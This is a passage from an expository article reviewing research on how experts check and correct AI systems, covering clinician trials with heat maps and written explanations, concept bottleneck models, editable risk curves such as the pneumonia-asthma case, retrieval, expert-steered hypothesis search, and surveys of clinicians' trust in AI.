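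Fok and Weld also object to the usual standard of appropriate reliance, under which following a wrong answer is always a mistake. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, it is sensible for her to follow the AI when she is unsure, even when it turns out to be wrong. They would judge her by whether she followed whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the AI. By that standard, they argue, an explanation rarely helps her more than knowing when the AI tends to make mistakes, unless it helps her verify the answer.

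### Experiments with clinicians

Fok and Weld acknowledge that an explanation can also help by exposing a blatant flaw, such as a lung cancer model highlighting something outside the lung. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested a nearly identical situation in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. They had the symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and for some patients an AI prediction with or without a heat map.

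Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from 73% without AI.

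| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the study can't rule out that the maps helped somewhat. But colour on the bones instead of the lungs is about as clear a warning as a heat map can give, and clinicians still lost about nine points of accuracy. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Someone who has never learned how a model can go wrong might think the colour on the bones was just drawn imprecisely.

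*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which heat maps also added little. The surgeons' accuracy on brain scans was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

Written reasons seem to have done better in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave them 20 published cases with scans and asked them to diagnose each in their own words. One group worked without AI. The other groups received GPT-4's advice as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

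| Form of advice | AI's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy (points) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped the radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes, but the last column doesn't support this very well. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They followed wrong diagnoses clearly less often only when compared with the group that saw a list. A list of five may look complete, which could discourage radiologists from considering other diagnoses.

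Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more case out of 20 right when it wrote out its reasoning, which could raise the radiologists' average by up to five points. The reasoning still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were right or all were wrong, but this leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

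GPT-4 alone also did better than any group of radiologists. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since written reasons about a scan rarely let a reader verify the diagnosis the way a marked path lets someone verify the solution to a maze. The result would also fit the simpler explanation that the radiologists rejected too much good advice.

The explanations Chanda and colleagues gave dermatologists were easier to check. Each named a feature that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and marked where it appeared on the mole, so the doctor could look for herself. Average accuracy was 2.8 points higher with explanations than with plain predictions. However, the dermatologists always saw the plain predictions first and later diagnosed the same images with explanations, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye tracker instead of a webcam, the gain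 was 2.3 points and could have been due to chance.

Chanda and colleagues used eye tracking to count the dermatologists' *fixations*, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. With predictions alone, the dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations per image when they agreed with the AI and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were higher, at 16.7 and 22.7, perhaps only because there was more on the screen. When the AI was wrong, the number of fixations did not differ significantly with and without explanations, so the study provides no clear evidence that explanations made the dermatologists look harder at the images where it mattered most.

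Some reviews are more optimistic. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* concludes that clinicians with explainable tools often do better than clinicians or AI alone, because specialists can notice when a model relies on a shortcut. But this comparison doesn't show what the explanations contributed, which requires another group using the same AI without them. Jabbour and colleagues included such a group and did not find the benefit from noticing shortcuts.

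### When students can't check the reasons

Checking an explanation also depends on what the reader knows. Anyone who knows what a maze is can see that a line through a wall is a mistake, but a medical student may not know enough to find the mistake in a fluent diagnosis. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. The students answered 25 exam questions with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. The researchers wrote the misleading explanations to sound plausible, often by drawing a false conclusion from true statements.

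Students got 21% of the questions right without an explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones, according to the news report *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* (Solan, 2026). The gain from correct explanations was not statistically significant.

The drop in correct answers from 21% to 9% understates how strongly the misleading explanations influenced the students, because they got few questions right even without explanations. When students saw a misleading explanation, 70% of their wrong answers were the option it promoted, compared with 25% for students who saw no explanation. Across all answers, students chose that option about 64% of the time with the misleading explanation and 20% without it. Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence by about the same amount, from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale.

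Correct explanations helped students little, while misleading ones had a large effect. This is puzzling, because if students simply believed what they read, the correct explanations should have raised their scores much more. The misleading ones may have pointed more directly to a particular option. The questions were also so hard that students without help scored about as well as they would have by guessing among five options. The trial is good evidence that students will follow reasons they can't check, but weaker evidence that correct reasons are useless to them.

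Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that the trial resembled an exam more than clinical work. They contrast it with a year-long survey of 372 senior students who used AI under the supervision of experienced doctors. Students who used AI more reported greater knowledge of it later, which in turn was associated with higher critical thinking scores. But the students rated themselves, so the survey doesn't show that they got better at finding mistakes.

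*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students with a language model diagnosed joint and immune diseases more accurately than either unaided students or the model alone. Fok and Weld found this kind of complementary performance to be rare. The comparison doesn't show whether the students benefited from the model's reasons or from combining its suggested diagnoses with what they already knew.

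### Proofs that a computer can check

Some reasons require much less judgement from the reader. *Lie to Me* describes a method in which a language model translates a question into a computer program, which is then run to produce the answer. The program therefore accurately shows how the answer was produced, though it may answer a different question from the one the user asked.

Mathematicians can go further with *formal proofs*. A formal proof gives every definition and step in a precise language, and a program called a *proof checker*, such as Lean, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check works the same way whether an AI found the proof by insight or by trying thousands of dead ends. The program checks every step, however long the proof is, and rejects any step that sounds right but doesn't follow.

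But an expert still has something to check, as in the classification of finite simple groups. A *group* is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as prime numbers are of whole numbers. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

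With a formal proof, a mathematician no longer has to check those steps by hand, but she still has to check that the computer has proved the right theorem. A group is simple if it has more than one element and its only *normal* subgroups are itself and the one containing a single element. (A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, and a normal one meets an extra condition.) If someone left the word "normal" out of the definition, only the groups in the simplest of the infinite families would count as simple. It would still be true that every finite simple group is on the list, but a student could prove it in a few lines. The proof checker would accept that proof, even though nearly all of the real theorem would be missing.

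The expert has to check the list just as carefully. If it left out a group that belongs there, the theorem would be false, and a sound checker would not accept a proof of it. But if one entry was so broad that it covered groups it shouldn't, the proof could still pass while establishing less than mathematicians think. In an extreme case, a list that ended with "and any other finite simple group" would make the theorem true by definition. The expert also has to check whether the formal statement includes the claim that every group on the list exists and is simple, because a proof that the list is complete doesn't establish this.

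She can test the definitions on examples she already understands. The 60 rotations of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, form a simple group. Under the faulty definition, this group wouldn't be simple, because the rotations around a single axis form a smaller group inside it. If she asked for a formal proof that it is simple, the attempt would fail and reveal the missing word.

She should also use the proof checker to list the unproved assumptions the theorem depends on, because formal languages let authors assume a statement and prove it later. Then she has to trace each definition back through the ones it relies on, since the definition of a simple group uses that of a normal subgroup, which uses that of a group. This is far less work than reading 15,000 pages, but it takes someone who knows what the theorem is supposed to state.

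## Adding expert knowledge and private data to correct the AI

When an expert finds a mistake in an AI's answer, the quickest remedy is to ignore the answer. That protects one patient or experiment, but the system will probably repeat the mistake. Experts can also add their knowledge to the system, using methods that differ in how many other answers a correction affects.

| What the expert supplies | What changes | What can stay wrong |
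|---|---|---|
| A corrected finding, such as "no bone spur" | One prediction | The next X-ray with the same problem |
| Parts of the image that shouldn't matter | The model, after retraining | Shortcuts that nobody has marked |
| A redrawn risk curve | Every prediction that uses the curve | Other curves with the same flaw |
| Documents or data | Answers that draw on them | Whatever the model learned earlier |
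| Comments on proposed hypotheses | The direction of a search | Anything the expert didn't think to mention |

### Correcting a single finding

Most image models go straight from pixels to a diagnosis, so a radiologist who notices a misread detail has nowhere to enter the correction. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave her a place for it by splitting the model into two stages. The first stage, g, turns an image x into a list of findings that people can name, called *concepts*. The second stage, f, receives only that list and makes the prediction:

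prediction = f(g(x))

For knee X-rays, the model predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using concepts that included bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Suppose a simplified second stage calculates the grade as 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 1.2 × spur. If the first stage outputs 1 for both concepts, the grade is 2.0. The radiologist sees that the "spur" is only a flaw in the image and changes its value to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.8. Her correction doesn't change the model, so she will have to repeat it on the next image with that flaw.

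In Koh and colleagues' tests, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But a computer made the corrections by copying in values that radiologists had already recorded, so nobody had to work out which values were wrong, and there was no risk of someone changing a correct value to a wrong one.

Even perfect corrections made one model slightly worse. Koh and colleagues had trained it in a way that gave much more weight to the final grade than to the concepts, and its concept values did not match the real findings well. A common explanation for such failures is *leakage*, in which a concept's value carries information about something else. For example, a first stage might output 0.6 for "bone spur" whenever the bone looks dense, because density helps to predict the grade. A radiologist who correctly changes the value to 0 also removes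 the information about density. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 85% accuracy and the model reaches 90%, the leakage is 5 percentage points.

Newer designs deal with this in different ways. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits leakage during training, and its models became more accurate each time another group of concepts was corrected. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be harmless as long as corrections don't overwrite the extra information, since some models that allow leakage respond to corrections at least as well as models with hardly any. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* gives the concepts to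 a language model, which makes the diagnosis. Correcting the concepts improved its accuracy on every set of skin images tested. The corrections in that study and in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* were again simulated.

Real doctors have benefited less from correcting concepts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 dermatology doctors and trainees to each diagnose ten skin images with help from a concept model. Five never changed a concept. The other seven made 93 changes across about 32 images, and only 14 of the changes altered the model's diagnosis. Nearly half of the 93 looked more like doctors testing what a slider would do than correcting the model. Accuracy did not improve significantly, though a study with 12 participants could easily miss a moderate benefit.

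Expert corrections may also add little accuracy, because most of the values being reviewed are already right. Furby's model judged 22 concepts per image and got about 91% of them right, so a typical image had 20 right values and two wrong ones. If a doctor reviews 100 such values, fixes six of the nine wrong ones and spoils four of the 91 right ones, accuracy rises only from 91% to 93%. If she spoils seven, it falls to 90%. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scores corrections by how much they improve the final prediction when people can change only a fixed number of concepts, because the benefit depends on which concepts they choose.

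*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, had 363 lay people sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, using concepts such as "time pressure". Accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% with the AI's verdict alone, and 83% with the concepts, whether or not people could change them. Seeing the concepts helped most when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people who saw concepts they couldn't change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict.

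In a second task, 342 people had to tell apart two species of sparrow. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both tasks that correcting concepts helps when people find the task hard, can easily recognise the concepts, and actually use the controls. The first two conditions make sense, because someone who has never heard of a Savannah sparrow can still see whether a bird has a striped chest. The third is harder to interpret, because people chose whether to use the controls, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

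### Telling a model what to ignore

Correcting concepts doesn't help much with the pneumonia model that relied on a scanner mark, because "scanner mark" is unlikely to be on its list of concepts. The expert needs to change what the model uses instead. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) presents a way to do this during training. The expert marks the parts of each input that shouldn't matter, and training penalises the model for being sensitive to them.

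Training normally searches for the model with the smallest *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Ross and colleagues added a term:

loss = prediction error + λ × sum of (A × sensitivity)²

A is 1 for a pixel the expert has marked as irrelevant and 0 for any other. Sensitivity is how much the model's output changes when that pixel changes slightly, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. (A further standard term, left out here, keeps the model's internal weights small.)

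Suppose one version of the pneumonia model relies on the mark, with a prediction error of 0.30 and a sensitivity to the mark of 0.5. Another version relies on the lungs, with an error of 0.40 and a sensitivity to the mark of 0.1. Without the penalty, training selects the first version because its error is lower. With λ = 1, the first version's total is 0.30 + 0.5² = 0.55 and the second's is 0.40 + 0.1² = 0.41, so training selects the second.

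Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch identified the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary model got 99.6% right in training and 55% in the test. Penalising the model for using the patches overcame the problem. The penalty discourages the model from using areas an expert has marked but doesn't forbid it, because the expert may have marked them carelessly.

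For cases where experts don't know what to mark, Ross and colleagues proposed training a series of models, each penalised for using whatever the earlier ones had relied on most. An expert can then compare accurate models that work in different ways and choose the one whose reasons make the most sense.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the penalty to a real scientific problem, detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet plants. Their model classified images of small discs cut from the leaves. With *hyperspectral* images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph, it was 99% accurate, which was suspiciously high because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Heat maps showed that the model was identifying infected samples from the agar, the gel on which the discs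 lay. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, but the model couldn't use that difference in a farmer's field, where there is no agar.

A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, and the team retrained the model with the background marked as irrelevant. The heat maps now highlighted the leaf, often the disease spots. Accuracy fell to 95%, but this doesn't mean that the model got worse at recognising the disease, because the test images contained the same telltale agar as the training images. When the researchers replaced the background with an average colour taken from whole images, the original model did no better than guessing (50%), while the corrected one got 82%. With an average taken only from backgrounds, the original model got 81% and the corrected one 87%.

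The correction didn't fully work on a second model, which used ordinary colour photographs and kept relying partly on the background whatever settings the team tried. Schramowski and colleagues also point out that the method needs heat maps that describe the model faithfully. If the map is wrong, the expert may approve a model that still uses the agar. For an infected leaf without visible spots, even a plant scientist can't be sure what the right reason would look like.

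### Editing a model that experts can read

Some models are simple enough for an expert to change directly. The best-known case comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one of the project's systems, which learned readable rules, rated patients with asthma as having a *lower* risk of dying.

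In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. The rule that asthma lowers risk was therefore true of these patients, but using it to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous. Suppose that 5 in 100 asthmatic patients die when they go to intensive care and that 20 in 100 would die at home. A model trained on hospital records correctly learns a risk of 5%. If doctors send these patients home because 5% is low, they take away the treatment that made it low, and the death rate rises to 20%.

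Whether the model is wrong therefore depends on what it is used for. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the same kind of model good for health insurers, who want to forecast what will happen under normal care, but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, and they had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on one of the project's datasets and found that it also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too got faster or more intensive care. The rule-based system hadn't learned these patterns.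 *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* concludes that the data had problems besides asthma, which nobody could see until they had a readable model.

The readable model is a *generalised additive model*. It looks up a score for each factor on a separate curve and adds them:

risk score = baseline + score for age + score for asthma + …

The 2015 version also includes scores for a few pairs of factors. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the total score into a probability. For example, if a hypothetical patient's baseline and other scores add up to −1.0, her risk of death is 27%. An asthma score of −1.0 lowers the total to −2.0 and the risk to 12%. Deleting the asthma score returns her risk to 27%, which might lead a doctor to admit her to hospital instead of sending her home with a prescription.

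On the pneumonia data, this kind of model was slightly more accurate than two methods that are much harder to read. But these models become harder to read as the number of terms grows. An expert can go through the pneumonia model's 56 terms in an afternoon, but a second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit such curves without writing code. A physician can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, delete it or make it rise steadily. The program shows how each edit changes the model's accuracy, both overall and for the patients affected, and keeps a history of edits so that others can see and undo them.

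In one model of sepsis in children, the predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104 °F. The physician on the team could think of no physiological reason for this. Doctors may have waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, and so treated these children for sepsis too late for it to be counted in the data. The physician flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't underestimate these children's risk.

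It was just as important to know what not to change. The curve for breathing rate had small fluctuations where the risk ought to rise. Replacing that section with a straight line would have removed them, but also a plateau at moderately fast rates. Such rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who don't need treatment for sepsis, so the team chose a gentler edit that kept the plateau. A data scientist without medical training would probably have had no reason to prefer the gentler edit.

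Wang and colleagues also edited the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, so asthmatic patients get an average score for that factor. An average score is safer than a low one, but it may still be too low, and the edit adds no evidence about the right score.

Another edit raised the predicted risk for people over 100, whom the model had rated about as safe as people 30 years younger. It produced two new errors among 5,000 patients, lowering overall accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. But the edit affected only 28 patients, so it made the prediction wrong for one in 14 of them. Women were disproportionately affected because they tend to live longer. The physicians accepted the errors because they would rather give unnecessary care to a robust centenarian than deny care to a frail one. For prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, Wang and colleagues would put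 more weight on avoiding them.

Accuracy on old records can't show whether such edits are right. A model scores well on those records by predicting that asthmatics will survive, just as a model scored well on the leaf images by using the agar. Deleting the asthma score may lower the model's measured accuracy while making it safer to use. So someone who knows how hospitals treated these patients has to justify the edit with knowledge from outside the data.

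Experts don't always agree on what to edit. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model that predicts whether people will repay loans. At very low levels of debt, the model's score for repayment rose as debt increased. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one to make the trend consistent and the other to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. Another wanted to ask a finance expert first. A lender could end up with a different model from the same data depending on who edited it. One participant worried that the program would let people add whatever relationship they liked.

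### Giving the system documents and data

Experts can give a large language model material to work from, although they can't redraw a curve inside it. In *retrieval*, the system searches a collection, such as a hospital's treatment protocols or a laboratory's notebooks, and adds the passages it finds to the question before the model answers. Because the model itself doesn't change, the collection is easy to update, but new material affects an answer only if the search finds it. SCILIRE works similarly when it reuses corrected table entries as examples.

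Suppose most published methods grow a bacterium at 37 °C, but a laboratory has found that its strain grows better at 30 °C. The laboratory adds its protocol to the documents the AI searches, and a new student asks the AI what temperature to use. The search may miss the protocol or find an outdated version. Even if it finds the right page, the model may answer with either temperature, because 37 °C appeared many times in its training data and 30 °C appears only in the retrieved page. If it answered "37 °C" and linked to the protocol, the answer would look well supported to anyone who didn't open the link.

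The laboratory can test whether the model is using its protocol by changing the temperature to 31 °C in a test copy and asking again. If the answer changes to 31 °C, the model is using the document. If it stays at 37 °C, the model is probably relying on what it learned earlier. Researchers use a similar method when they plant hints to test a model's reasoning.

The system shouldn't always follow the document either, because the 30 °C might be a local discovery or a typing error, and the page alone doesn't show which. When the two sources conflict, it would be more useful for the system to show both values, with the protocol's date and author, so that someone who knows the strain can decide.

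Documents can also help an expert interpret a prediction without changing it. Chari (2024), in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, built a prototype for people with type 2 diabetes. It showed their predicted risk of kidney disease and answered questions using their records and a published diabetes guideline. One of the main themes in sessions with a panel of clinicians was whether they could act on the information. The HIV clinicians described earlier had also wanted a risk score they could act on.

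Private data can answer questions that published data can't, but they also reflect the practices of the place that collected them. The asthma pattern came from hospitals' own records, and adding more records from the same hospitals would only have strengthened it.

### Steering a search for hypotheses

In exploratory research, an expert may have to tell the system which questions are worth asking before there is an answer to correct. AutoDiscovery, a system from Ai2, starts with a dataset but no research question. Language models propose a hypothesis, plan an analysis, write and run the code, and interpret the result. The system then continues in directions that have produced surprising results.

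It measures surprise by asking a language model many times how likely the hypothesis is, both before and after the analysis. The answers range from "definitely false" (0) through "uncertain" (0.5) to "definitely true" (1). Suppose the model answers ten times before the analysis, and six answers are "maybe false" (0.25) and four are "uncertain", for an average of 0.35. If seven of the ten answers afterwards are "maybe true" (0.75) and three are "definitely true", the average rises to about 0.83, a shift of 0.48. The score shows only how much the result changed the language model's estimate, and an oncologist might find the same result obvious or meaningless.

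Majumder, Linak and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, tried the system on data from 1,097 breast cancer patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that researchers have studied for years. In a first run without expert help, it tested 100 hypotheses at about 19 cents each. The analysis made 27 of them more believable, but the team judged none of the 100 clinically useful.

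A breast cancer specialist then wrote notes on 26 of the 27 (the other was a duplicate), explaining what was wrong with them or how they might matter to patients. The longest note was 47 words, and the work took about four hours. With these notes, the system tested another 500 hypotheses and found 13 with a large shift towards being true. The team took an interest in the third-ranked one, which concerned *lobular* cancer. This type accounts for about 15% of breast cancers in the United States, and doctors have regarded it as a poor target for drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. In the data, two genes related to those drugs were more active in lobular tumours than in the more common *ductal* ones.

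Majumder and colleagues credit the specialist's notes with the improvement, and the notes probably did help. But the second run also tested five times as many hypotheses, which gave it more chances to find something. The share of hypotheses that became more believable was 22%, compared with 27% in the first run, so if the notes helped, it was by leading the system to more relevant questions. A fair test would run another 500 hypotheses without the notes. The specialist was an expert in immunotherapy and the finding was also about immunotherapy, so a specialist in surgery might have steered the same search towards something else.

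The team then looked for the pattern elsewhere, which is essential after 500 attempts because some patterns will appear by chance. In a European dataset, both genes were again more active in lobular tumours, but only slightly. The median for one was 5.54, compared with 5.48 in ductal tumours (p = 0.034), and the result for the other was similar. In the laboratory, 12 lobular tumours contained more of the relevant immune cells than samples of normal breast tissue. This supports the idea that the immune system is active in lobular tumours, but doesn't confirm that it is more active there than in ductal tumours, which weren't included in the comparison.

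The idea was not entirely new. Majumder and colleagues cite earlier studies that had suggested it, including a small trial in which an immunotherapy drug shrank tumours in two of three lobular patients and one of 13 ductal patients. According to GeekWire's *AI turns up a promising finding in cancer data*, the researchers caution that their results don't prove immunotherapy would work in lobular cancer. The results do give a reason to stop excluding these patients from trials.

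AutoDiscovery has also reproduced well-known findings about melanoma and breast cancer and rated them unsurprising, which Ai2 takes as support for the system's accuracy. This is mildly reassuring, though such findings were probably in the language model's training data. In *Ai2's AutoDiscovery Uses AI to Find Hidden Hypotheses in Big Data*, Majumder told The AI Economy that scientists also found about 60% to 70% of the system's hypotheses surprising, but that perhaps one or two would be worth a paper.

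Adding expert notes between runs is a rather crude way to steer the AI. In Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), Majumder argues that current agents are still hard to redirect during a long investigation, when a new result or paper changes what is worth pursuing. Providence Swedish Cancer Institute in Seattle, whose researchers worked on the breast cancer study, is now installing AutoDiscovery in its own cloud to search protected patient data. Ai2 (2026) says this keeps the data within Providence. Outsiders may find it harder to repeat an analysis of this data than one of a public dataset, so a second source of patients will matter even more.

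### Which surprises to remove

An expert who corrects a system can also introduce her own mistakes. A mistaken edit to a risk curve affects more patients than a mistaken correction to one X-ray, because the model applies the curve to everyone it assesses afterwards. The edited curve may also look more trustworthy than the original because an expert approved it.

When an AI's result conflicts with an expert's own work, the mistake may be in the expert's work, and correcting the AI to match it can preserve the error. At an event that Ai2 reported on, a journal editor described a researcher who used an AI system to test algorithms from his published papers. The system flagged an error in one of them. He investigated, concluded that the AI was right and asked the journal to retract the paper.

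It is harder to notice when a true but unexpected finding has been removed, because people who never saw it don't know it is missing. The asthma pattern and the lobular cancer pattern both contradicted what doctors believed. Researchers were right to keep the asthma pattern out of admission decisions, but a careful oncologist with an editing tool might have removed the lobular cancer pattern because it also made no clinical sense.

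Someone could explain the asthma pattern: asthmatic patients had received intensive care, which the model's advice would have taken away. But nobody had such an explanation for the lobular tumour pattern, and it appeared again in other patients. When a pattern contradicts what an expert knows, she has a good reason to investigate it but a weak reason to delete it. Sometimes she has to act before she has an explanation, as with the patients over 100, because leaving the pattern in could lead to deaths. It then makes sense to keep the original model and a record of the edit, so that someone can reverse it if the centenarians turn out to be as robust as they appeared in the data.

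## How checking changes trust

An expert who checks an AI's answers week after week also forms a view of the system, and that view affects how closely she checks the next answer. She may reject good advice after a few bad mistakes, or stop checking after a long run of right answers. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to measure both what she believes about the system and what she does.

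### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers measure beliefs with questionnaires. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) asked radiologists to rate 12 statements, such as "This model is trustworthy", from 1 to 5, and averaged the ratings. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked participants three questions about each AI recommendation: how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. Averaging these answers mixes belief with intention, because someone who doubts a recommendation but has no better idea could trust it little and still be likely to act on it.

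Measures of reliance can be ambiguous too. Choudhury and colleagues counted accepted and rejected recommendations. They counted 50 missing decisions as rejections, but half of the participants had only 45 seconds for each case, and some people may have run out of time. Ewals and colleagues had radiologists assess lung scans, then showed them the AI's findings and recorded any changes. A radiologist who changes nothing may distrust the AI, or she may already have found the same nodules, as happened in 26 of 140 assessments.

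A rise in trust can do good or harm, depending on how often the AI is right. Suppose a training course makes clinicians accept ten more recommendations without making them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. About nine of the extra ten will be right if the AI is right 90% of the time, but only about five if it is right half the time. A questionnaire could show the same rise in trust in both cases. A better course would teach clinicians to trust right recommendations more and wrong ones less, which might leave their average trust unchanged.

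### What experts say about their trust

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, most of whom worked in intensive care or emergency departments. 79% agreed that understanding an AI's output increases trust, and 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. These statements are about different things, and a nurse can believe both that understanding would raise her trust and that today's systems are unreliable. The 32-point difference is therefore weak support for Darla and colleagues' view that trust depends on transparency. The 79% is also partly a prediction, since only 22 of the 57 had used AI in clinical practice.

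The clinicians surveyed trusted AI less for sicker patients. For a stable patient on an ordinary ward, 75% would trust it, compared with 47% for a patient who was getting worse and 44% for one who was critically ill. That is sensible if mistakes do more harm to sicker patients. But when the researchers took five clinicians through an invented case of septic shock, the clinicians were sceptical about using AI for routine steps, such as giving the first fluids, and more open to it for harder ones, such as choosing a drug to raise blood pressure. Five people are too few to overturn the survey, but their answers suggest that clinicians may most want help in the situations where they trust AI least, and have little use for it where a protocol already tells them what to do.

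Eight of 11 interviewees preferred a mock alert that didn't mention AI. The alerts differed in other ways, so the wording may not have been the reason. If it was, a hospital could raise trust by removing the mention of AI, without improving the advice, and clinicians would lose a reason to check it.

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five psychologists at a Danish online clinic, held while they tried out a system on invented patients. The system used questionnaire answers to predict whether a patient needed treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It also showed how certain each prediction was and which factors counted for and against it. The psychologists were willing to let it send clear cases on to an interview, but one objected to letting it turn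 anyone away. They also wanted the patients' own written descriptions, which the system couldn't use and which might mention a risk of suicide, for example.

Scientists are using AI more and worrying about it more. Wiley's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025), a press release from the academic publisher, reports that the share of researchers using AI rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share concerned about inaccuracies and hallucinations rose from 51% to 64%. If the 2025 figures cover all 2,430 respondents, at least 48% of them both use AI and worry about its errors.

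Wiley's explanation is that experience has made researchers more cautious. Another of its findings fits this. In the first survey, researchers thought AI already outperformed people in more than half of the uses listed, but a year later they thought so for fewer than a third. These are totals for each year, though, so they don't show whether any individual researcher changed their mind. Some of the new users may have been worried before they started using AI.

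Worry doesn't show how much people check, either. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same type of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise. These messages are evidence of what people do, but they don't include checks made outside the chat, such as opening a cited paper in another window.

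### Where words and behaviour seem to part

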